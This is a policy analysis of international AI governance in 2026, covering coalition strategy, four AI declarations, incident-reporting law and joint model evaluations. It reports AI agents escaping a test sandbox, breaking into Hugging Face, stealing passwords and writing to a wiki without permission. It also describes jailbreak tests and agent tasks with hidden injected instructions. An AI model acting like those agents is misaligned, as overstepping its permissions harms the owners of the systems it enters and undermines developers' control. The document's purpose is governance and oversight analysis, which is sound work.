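A third option is to leave the forum. In the 1990s, governments frustrated by weak, consensus-based rules on landmines negotiated a complete ban outside the same Geneva treaty. More than 120 countries signed it in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Members got a much stricter rule than consensus would have allowed, but it restrained only those willing to accept it. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to withdraw because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. A coalition that leaves a consensus forum should therefore choose a rule its members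 can live with even if a great power ignores it, such as one on incident warnings.

### Breadth and depth

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* why a treaty that everyone obeys may have achieved very little. Other scholars had pointed out that governments comply with most treaties even when nobody enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that many of those treaties are shallow, meaning that they lead states to do little they would not have done anyway. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

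An invented example shows how this affects the choice of members. Ten governments are negotiating the minimum time developers must test a model before releasing it. The most reluctant government rejects any minimum, the next will accept up to 10 days, and each one after that will accept 10 days more, up to 90. Developers in all ten countries already test for 20 days.

| Governments in the agreement | Longest period all of them accept | Extra testing per country | Total extra days |
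|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No minimum | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 days | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 days | 10 days | 70 |
| 5 | 50 days | 30 days | 150 |
| 4 | 60 days | 40 days | 160 |
| 2 | 80 days | 60 days | 120 |

All eight members would comply with the eight-member agreement, but it would have no effect. A four-member agreement would add the most testing in total, while a two-member agreement would be strict but cover too few countries. The totals count countries rather than compute, so if all the leading developers were based in the countries with the three most reluctant governments, even the best coalition in the table would achieve almost nothing.

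*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), a later paper by the same political scientists, suggests a way around part of this trade-off. It argues that states can reach deeper cooperation if the most committed begin alone and admit others as they become willing to meet the standard. The order matters because reluctant founders would help write the rule, whereas later members have to accept most of it as it stands. Governments excluded at the start may resent this, especially if it seems to happen to them every time.

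### Who backed the four texts of 2026

Governments and companies backed four prominent texts on AI in 2026. The Delhi declaration, from India's summit in February, has the most support, with backing from 86 countries, including the United States and China. The other three followed in the last four months of the year.

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on September 21. News reports have differed on how many countries signed and whether France was one of them. The official list, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland appearing twice because both its president and its prime minister signed. France is not on the list. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and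 the Commission, and also recorded France as absent, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. The list is open to new names, so the total depends on the date.

The published lists of signatories to the Paris Call of November 9 also differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil-society signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI and all the civil-society signatories.

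In the Dutch version and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version omits verification. The omission may be left over from an earlier draft, but verification, or checking whether others keep their promises, is among the hardest parts of any AI agreement, and a reluctant signatory could point to the version without it. Treaties avoid such confusion by naming a depositary, an office that keeps the official text and list of parties. A voluntary declaration could easily do the same.

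The Bridgetown Call to Action came out of a summit that Barbados and the UN hosted on November 23. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety organisations, universities and civil society took part, according to the Chinese-language news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). Such a conference can bring poorer countries' demands to possible donors' attention, but its appeal does not commit a government as a leader's signature does.

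### Comparing the clauses

| | Delhi declaration | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown Call to Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | 86 countries | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | A summit of more than 250 participants |
| What it asks of companies | Voluntary measures on security | Mandatory testing before release, and access for independent evaluators | Disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, and outside evaluation "where appropriate" | More investment in poorer countries' AI capacity |
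| What it asks of governments | Cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Common standards and shared reports of serious incidents | Published test findings, protected channels for whistleblowers, clearer liability | More investment in poorer countries' AI capacity |
| Institutions | Voluntary platforms for sharing resources | Explore a body to set standards and enable verification | Explore a mechanism for sharing incident information | Participants backed an international initiative on human control of frontier AI |

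The Delhi declaration has the widest support of the four and the weakest commitments. Its backers prefer voluntary measures by industry, and the United States and China could both endorse it because neither had to change its policy. Officials can still use its language on access and trustworthy AI as an agreed starting point with either great power, but it is not evidence that 86 countries support compulsory testing.

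Signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian Call ask for much more. They want companies to carry out mandatory tests before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. But no frontier developer signed, and no government promised to pass a law requiring the tests, which are voluntary without one. The Call is best understood as a statement of what roughly twenty governments want in a rule.

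In Paris, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed alongside governments, and the demands became softer. Under the text, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets evaluators in would not have to do anything new, and a company that does not could say that access was inappropriate. Leaders can easily demand strict tests from companies that are not in the room, but companies that are expected to sign can bargain over the wording.

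The promise on shutdowns is stronger, as developers commit to build mechanisms that can stop model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing such models' safeguards but do not specify what anyone must do about it.

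Governments also made some concrete promises. They will publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, create a public repository, and offer confidential channels to employees who want to report systemic risks. They were more cautious about incidents, agreeing only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires nothing in countries that have no such standards.

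CeSIA, the French safety group whose criticism Stanciuc reported, has a point, since the declaration has no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk. Still, the declaration probably comes closest of the four to changing a developer's conduct because some developers signed it, although Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories did not.

The coalitions behind these texts overlap. Five of the six governments on Canada's list for the Paris Call, all but France, had already signed the Finnish-Norwegian text. Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa had signed in September but were not on either November list. Britain was not on the September lists but joined in Paris. Three days after the Paris declaration, ministers from Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement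 of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That agreement creates no legal obligations either, but it would be a sensible place to start merging the two texts before officials have to maintain both.

### Safety in return for access

Many governments outside the richest countries worry more about missing out on AI than about stopping it. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix found similar concerns elsewhere. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access, the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a proposed fund for AI capacity, and India defended each country's right to develop its own models. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to any pre-emptive regulation, so better access would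 probably not win him over.

Pakistan's concern is reasonable. If every country stopped at its current level of capability, the leading countries would keep their lead. A rule that only a handful of licensed laboratories may train powerful models would make the world safer if it worked, but it would also protect those laboratories from competition. Governments that expect to be their permanent customers will want something in return for agreeing to the rule.

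The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, a specific restriction that inspectors could check. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers, in vague terms, to negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but many have since complained that they kept their side of the bargain while the nuclear powers did too little on disarmament.

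None of the four AI texts contains both sides of a possible bargain. Signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian Call want every region to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", but do not mention computing power or who would pay. Participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). No government has yet offered to fund this computing power in return for commitments on scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation.

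Richer members could gain by helping to pay for another country to take part. In the earlier invented reporting case, each of four members gains 0.6. Suppose a fifth country would have to train investigators first, so taking part would cost it 3 instead of 1. Its reports would benefit each of the others by 0.4, but it would receive only 2 in benefits and so lose 1 overall. If the four founders gave it 0.3 each, or 1.2 in total, it would gain 0.2 and they would gain 0.7 each, up from 0.6. Any total payment between 1.0 and 1.6 would leave all five better off. If the fifth country needs more than 1.6, the founders should look for a cheaper way for it to take part rather than pay more.

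What members can offer matters as much as how much they pay. European governments learned in June that they cannot guarantee access to American models. AMC Insights (2026), a memo published by Uppsala University, warns that a supplier state could also withhold only the most advanced capabilities. Middle powers can more credibly offer things they control, such as training for testers, evaluation results, time on their own computers and money, although a regional pool of computing power would still depend on imported processors.

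Some forms of access also make a safety rule work better. Barbados's prime minister argued at Bridgetown that a country unable to understand and supervise AI systems cannot protect its people. A shared computing centre could let a health ministry check whether a model gives safe advice in the local language before hospitals use it. But access to unrestricted copies of a model that is good at hacking might satisfy a demand for equal treatment while increasing everyone's risk, so negotiators should specify what "access" includes before they promise it.

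### Drafting for Guterres's deadline

At Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted comparable evaluations, common terminology and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

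The next Global Dialogue takes place in New York on May 3–4, 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. Governments could use the first meeting to compare drafts and the second to collect signatures, which would leave about five months before Guterres's deadline. Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons have produced only a decision to start drafting, so a detailed treaty is very unlikely in that time. A short text on incident contacts and common definitions is much more realistic. A few committed governments should write it before bringing it to the UN for others to join, because a draft that starts in a universal forum will probably lose its specific duties before anyone has tried them.

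The text should name who acts, what they do and by when, so that an outsider could tell whether they had done it. Compared with existing language, that might look like this:

| Current wording or demand | A version others could check |
|---|---|
| Paris signatories will explore whether an incident mechanism would help | Each government names an office that can receive urgent warnings at any hour, by May 1, 2027 |
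| Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | A developer that refuses a request from a recognised evaluator publishes its reasons within 30 days |
| The Bridgetown Call urges more investment in capacity | Each high-income member pays a stated amount into a common fund by a fixed date |
| Lists of signatories differ between government websites | One named government keeps the official text and a dated list |

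Negotiators should also phase in the duties so that each side can see whether the other has delivered before taking on its next obligation. A low-income member's duty to investigate incidents could begin only after the fund has paid for the member's investigators, and the fund could stop paying if the member never names an office to receive warnings. Donors might dislike such a firm link between funding and duties, but Pakistan and other countries worried about gatekeeping would have a better reason to sign.

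## Setting incident-reporting rules

A government that names an office to receive urgent warnings must also decide who should report to it, what they should report and how soon. California, New York, the EU and the OECD have each answered these questions. The AI agent incidents of 2026 give a fair idea of which incidents would be reported under those answers.

### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI (2026), they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that they took control of a server, collected passwords and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The AI Incident Database dates the break-in to July 11. Hugging Face stopped the attack, told law enforcement and published a disclosure on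 July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also found that the agents had entered accounts on four other services, and began notifying the owners directly.

Two earlier cases, both from May, took much longer to surface. In one, thousands of OpenAI's agents got round the restrictions on a German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to gather tips for their task. They had permission to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In the other, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*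 reports that OpenAI could not confirm this and said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks.

| Case | When it happened | Who first made it public | Formal report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, five days later | Yes |
| German wiki | May 2026 | Outside researchers, in September | Yes, according to the Commission |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers, in September | None by September 18 |

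Contrary to the Commission, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. In all three cases, the public first heard from someone other than the developer, so a system that accepts reports only from developers would have missed the earliest public warnings.

### What counts as an incident

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incidents", three of which require actual harm. The text published by CounselStack lists these as unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour,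 in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition.

Nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face break-in, so it would probably be reportable in either state only as deception. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an agent exploiting a flaw in its test environment has not deceived anyone.

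The EU's definition is wider. According to DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to even one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. But DLA Piper notes that the law leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI has read them fairly narrowly in choosing which cases to report.

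The OECD calls an event an AI incident if it leads to harm and an AI hazard if it could plausibly have done so. Its 2025 common reporting framework lists 29 criteria for describing an event. The framework can make reports comparable, but it is voluntary and has no deadline, so nobody has to file one. The European Commission aims to align with the framework in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk AI systems.

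OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its online incident monitor, classes the break-in as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. An AI system wrote the entry, which is not an official OECD view. Even so, the same event can be an incident under the OECD's definition, arguably one under the EU's and probably not one under California's. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked the Security Council in September for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

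A common definition should also include near misses. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw its models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. None of the laws clearly required OpenAI to report an escape that had harmed nobody. If OpenAI had told other laboratories in May, they would have had about six weeks to check their own test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

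Aviation authorities solved a similar problem by defining a "serious incident" as one with a high probability of an accident. Two aircraft that almost collide fall within that definition even if every passenger lands safely. Probability is harder to judge for AI, so a rule should use facts that an engineer can check:

- **Incident:** an AI system causes death, serious injury or serious damage, or enters someone else's system without permission.
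- **Near miss:** an AI system gets past a control meant to prevent one of those outcomes, whatever stopped it afterwards.

This near-miss definition would produce many reports. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters doubts that developers can turn the monitoring of individual agents into timely alerts across millions of runs. A sensible compromise would be to report near misses in a monthly summary, unless an agent reached the open internet or used a flaw that other companies' systems might share.

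### Who reports, and how quickly

| | California | New York | EU (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
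| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

The California column follows CounselStack. The EU wording comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Pozza, Scott and White confirm in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's governor has signed the final version.

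"Without undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the EU's code of practice sets fixed deadlines for its signatories' initial reports: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. One reason to require faster reports of a breach than of a death is that an intruder can keep spreading through a network while officials wait.

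When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. If it starts only at "discovery", a company could delay it by keeping its investigation open. New York's deadline also starts once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The Hugging Face case shows how hard such rules could be to enforce. HSF Kramer reports that OpenAI became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed it, but OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. If OpenAI first learned of it on July 16, a 72-hour limit would have expired on July 19, two days before the company came forward. If its staff noticed earlier, the limit would have expired earlier too. A regulator needs the company's internal records to know which date applies.

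Victims should be able to report too. California and New York both accept reports from the public. HSF Kramer notes that European and British data-protection law requires organisations to report a personal data breach even when no human attacker was involved. The deadline is usually 72 hours, so a victim may have to report before the developer does.

### The EU's exemption for testing

The AI Act may not cover escaped models because it exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, points out that the exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a supposedly contained test that reaches real systems counts as real-world testing.

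Küsters thinks the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* disagrees because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already available in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Sol's availability makes the wider reading of the duty persuasive here. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI held an unreleased research model chiefly responsible. An escape involving only such a model would be much easier to keep from the AI Office. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* includes incidents caused by a model's "development or use", which helps the Commission's case, but a recital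 guides interpretation and does not create a duty.

The Commission has pressed ahead despite this doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin reports. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc. It is the best-equipped AI regulator outside the two great powers, but it was still asking this about three months after the companies' disclosures. Stanciuc adds that a decision on formal proceedings could slip to January 2027.

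A coalition that writes a new rule can avoid this dispute by covering any model that enters someone else's system, whether or not its developer has released it.

### Confidentiality and analysis

Incident reports can contain instructions for repeating an attack, so some secrecy is necessary. California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records law. California's officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", but it is unclear from the text whether that includes foreign ministries.

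California and New York will both publish anonymised annual summaries. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the state's first by January 1, 2027, and New York's will follow a year later. These summaries can reveal trends, but they arrive far too late to warn anyone.

Companies also hesitate to report because they fear punishment. The Commission has tried to reassure them that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. American pilots have stronger protection. Since 1976, they have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Pilots have good reason to trust NASA because it does not issue their licences.

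AI developers would be harder to persuade to report incidents, because immunity is worth little to a company that expects no penalty. It would also be harder to keep them anonymous, because there are so few frontier laboratories that an informed reader could often guess which one had filed a report. A coalition could still separate the analysts who receive reports from the regulators who impose fines, while keeping the power to punish a company that hid an incident.

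Analysts also need evidence that the developer has not selected. The European Digital SME Alliance complained that almost everything known about the Hugging Face case came from the company responsible for it. OpenAI did bring in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour, but it could have chosen not to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, could help. Publishing all of these records would give criminals useful techniques, so a small group of investigators should see them first.

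### Warning the country at risk

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, by which time workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A member whose accident may send dangerous radiation across a border must "forthwith" notify the countries that are or may be physically affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the accident's nature, time and location. Members also maintain contact points that can receive a warning at any hour.

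None of the AI laws compared above requires anyone to warn an affected foreign country. At the Security Council, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately, with secure channels to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Both proposals would help, though Altman spoke five days after Euractiv reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident.

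The nuclear convention would need considerable adaptation. Meteorologists can predict where radiation will travel, and neighbouring countries can measure it when it arrives. An escaped agent can enter a computer on any continent, and often only its developer or its victim can detect it. A government knows where its reactors are but may not know that a company is running a dangerous test. The duty to notify would therefore have to begin with the developer, which might not know which country its agent had reached.

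The convention's short first message, which officials can send before explaining the cause, is still worth copying. An AI equivalent could cover which system the agent entered and when, what it took or changed, and how others can recognise the same activity.

### A worked example

Suppose a Californian developer tests an unreleased model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, on Monday, February 1, 2027. An agent escapes, enters the computer systems of a medical-records company in Nairobi, and copies passwords and patients' files. Nobody is hurt. The developer's staff discover this at noon on Thursday, February 4.

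| Rule | Must the developer report? | Latest date | Would Kenya be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the agent's conduct meets the deception test | February 19 | The law does not provide for it |
| New York | Only if it meets the same test | February 7 | Only if officials choose to share the report and may send it abroad |
| EU | Doubtful, because the model is unreleased | February 9, if the code's five-day limit applies | No duty to tell a country outside the EU |
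| OECD framework | No | None | Perhaps through news reports |
| Kenya's data-protection law | No, but the Nairobi company must | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | Yes |

Kenya would most likely learn of the intrusion from the victim. If the victim company noticed nothing, its 72-hour reporting deadline would start only when the developer told it about the intrusion, and none of the AI rules requires the developer to do so. Even then, Kenya's data-protection office might hear that someone had copied patients' files without learning that an AI agent had done it, or that the same agent might be inside a Kenyan bank.

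If a patient died because the agent's actions disrupted treatment, the event would clearly meet the American definitions. Regulators in California and New York would receive reports, but the Kenyan government would still have no right to one.

A better rule would require a developer to tell both the system's owner and the owner's national contact point within 24 hours of discovering the entry. If the developer could not identify the owner's country, it would tell a desk that the coalition's members run together, which would warn them all. On its own, Kenya cannot impose this rule on a Californian company, but it could write the duty into the contracts under which its ministries and banks buy AI. A larger coalition could do the same across all its members.

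### What states without frontier developers can contribute

In aviation, a country can lead a crash investigation without having its own aircraft manufacturer. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally takes charge, and the country where it was designed may send a representative. Ethiopia led the investigation after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed there in 2019, and French specialists read the flight recorders. Ethiopia, China and the EU grounded the model before the United States did.

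However, Ethiopia had the wreckage and flight recorders on its soil. After an AI intrusion, the affected country may have only the victim's logs, while the developer holds the agent's records and can alter the model within days. A coalition's rule should therefore require developers to preserve those records and give the affected country's investigators access to them.

States without AI developers can also find incidents that laboratories miss, because their hospitals, banks and telephone companies see how models behave in local languages and on older equipment. A central bank might notice three lenders failing on the same morning because they all use one model. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, cites a warning from the Bank of England's governor that one exploited weakness could spread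 quickly among institutions that share a few models and cloud providers. It calls for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after deployment, and for a trust fund to help poorer countries take part in UN discussions. That proposal would not cover a model's escape during testing, so a coalition should also require reports of incidents before deployment.

A small country could also host the shared desk. The host would need staff at all hours, secure communications and investigators whom other members trust, all of which would cost far less than a frontier laboratory. A country whose companies make no frontier models has less reason to hide a developer's mistakes.

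### How to tell when reporting is failing

A low number of reports may mean that little has gone wrong or that companies are keeping quiet. Officials can get a rough idea by comparing two independent lists. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, victims and researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported 12 of the 30 that outsiders found, or 40%. If they report the rest at the same rate, the true total is about

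(40 × 30) / 12 = 100 incidents.

The estimate will be too low if developers mainly report what outsiders have already exposed, because that makes the lists overlap more. It would also have been useless in 2026, because it needs more than the handful of cases known then.

Incompatible categories can produce the opposite error, counting the same event twice. The OECD's monitor has a second entry for the Hugging Face case, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). It records the removal of data and breaches of four other platforms, while the earlier entry records no theft of customer data and mentions only Hugging Face. Anyone who adds up the entries will count two incidents. The AI Incident Database groups 12 reports on the case under one number, and a coalition could require all its members to use such a shared number.

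Outsiders can't easily tell whether an office reads the reports it receives, so members should publish how many reports led to a warning or a follow-up question, and how long the first warning took. An office that receives 200 reports in a year and warns nobody is probably just storing them. Members should also send one another unannounced test messages at night to check whether their contact points respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs similar exercises with its members.

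## Setting evaluation rules

Even a fast incident warning arrives after an agent has entered someone's system. Evaluating models can reveal the danger earlier, but few governments can do it alone. According to a summary by Onmanorama (2026), the UN's scientific panel reported in July that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

### What an evaluation rule must fix

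A law that only requires developers to evaluate their models leaves almost every important decision to them. The law should first name the risks, because a model that is no help to someone building a weapon may still be very good at stealing from bank accounts, so a single safety score would be of little use to a finance ministry.

The depth of access limits which risks an evaluator can test. With query access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. This is enough to find out whether a public chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa. Evaluators need a version of a model without safeguards to learn what it could do if someone removed them, and they may need its reasoning records or access to its internal workings to look for hidden aims. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that query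 access is too shallow for many rigorous audits.

The timing of tests matters because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was still testing them, so a check just before release would have come too late. A rule could require tests before a developer lets a model act on its own inside the company, again before release, and after each major update.

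The rule must also specify who evaluates and who may publish. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers. The evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and keep working after one project ends. Some secrecy is still sensible, since a full account of a biological-weapons test could help an attacker. Canada's institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding dangerous test questions and details of how to defeat safeguards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

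Finally, the rule needs to specify what happens after a bad result, such as delaying the release, restricting who can use the model, or requiring the developer to fix the fault and test again. Otherwise, a developer can publish a terrible result and still release the model immediately.

### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China is not a member.

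After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus on measurement and confirms Britain's role as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which probably makes membership easier for a US administration that dislikes international rules. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

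The network's work is practical and voluntary. By February 2026 members had agreed that evaluators should state their objectives before they start, document their methods so others can repeat the tests, and consider different languages and cultures, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They met again in Seoul in July, around the time they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a test, how to draw out a model's full ability, and how to make results comparable. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer should stop.

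### Three joint tests

Members have published three joint tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

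| | Pilot, October–November 2024 | Second test, February 2025 | Third test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tested | Maths, reading and language ability | Safeguards in conversation | Agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information, with a separate cybersecurity strand |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
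| Lead institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| Main result | Maths scores differed by more than five points until the teams compared code | Acceptable answers averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other | Agents passed about 46% of tasks with one model and 23% with the other |

These models are far behind the best of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The methods and the differences between languages are more useful.

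In the second test, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the models, another AI model marked the answers, and native speakers checked the marks. Overall, results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English, but protection against jailbreaks was much weaker. At least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

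The gap did not always favour English. On privacy, English answers were worse than those in the best other language, by about eight points for one model and about 14 for the other. Vij and colleagues also found that the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave harmful instructions, and that the marking model often accepted such answers. The marking model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu.

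The third test gave agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, on phishing, impersonation and other fraud.

An agent could fail a task by doing something dangerous, by refusing a harmless request, or by being unable to carry one out, so a pass rate of 23% does not mean that it acted dangerously in the other 77% of cases. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. With only 156 tasks, chance alone could also move a score of 46% by about eight points in either direction. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

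Automated marking was less reliable for agents than for conversation. One marking model disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on automated marks would therefore get less reliable results in the languages it most needed to check.

Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in the three tests. The leaders always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya moved from marking Kiswahili answers in the second test to writing new tasks in the third, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them. There is no such record for Canada either, so income does not fully explain Kenya's role. Either country may have chosen its role. Australia, France and South Korea ran some tests of their own, and the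 European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

The other participants ran the third test without the United States, which is modest evidence that shared evaluation can continue when a great power stays away. Proceeding without it was easier because the tests were not binding and did not require confidential information from American labs.

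### Access by consent

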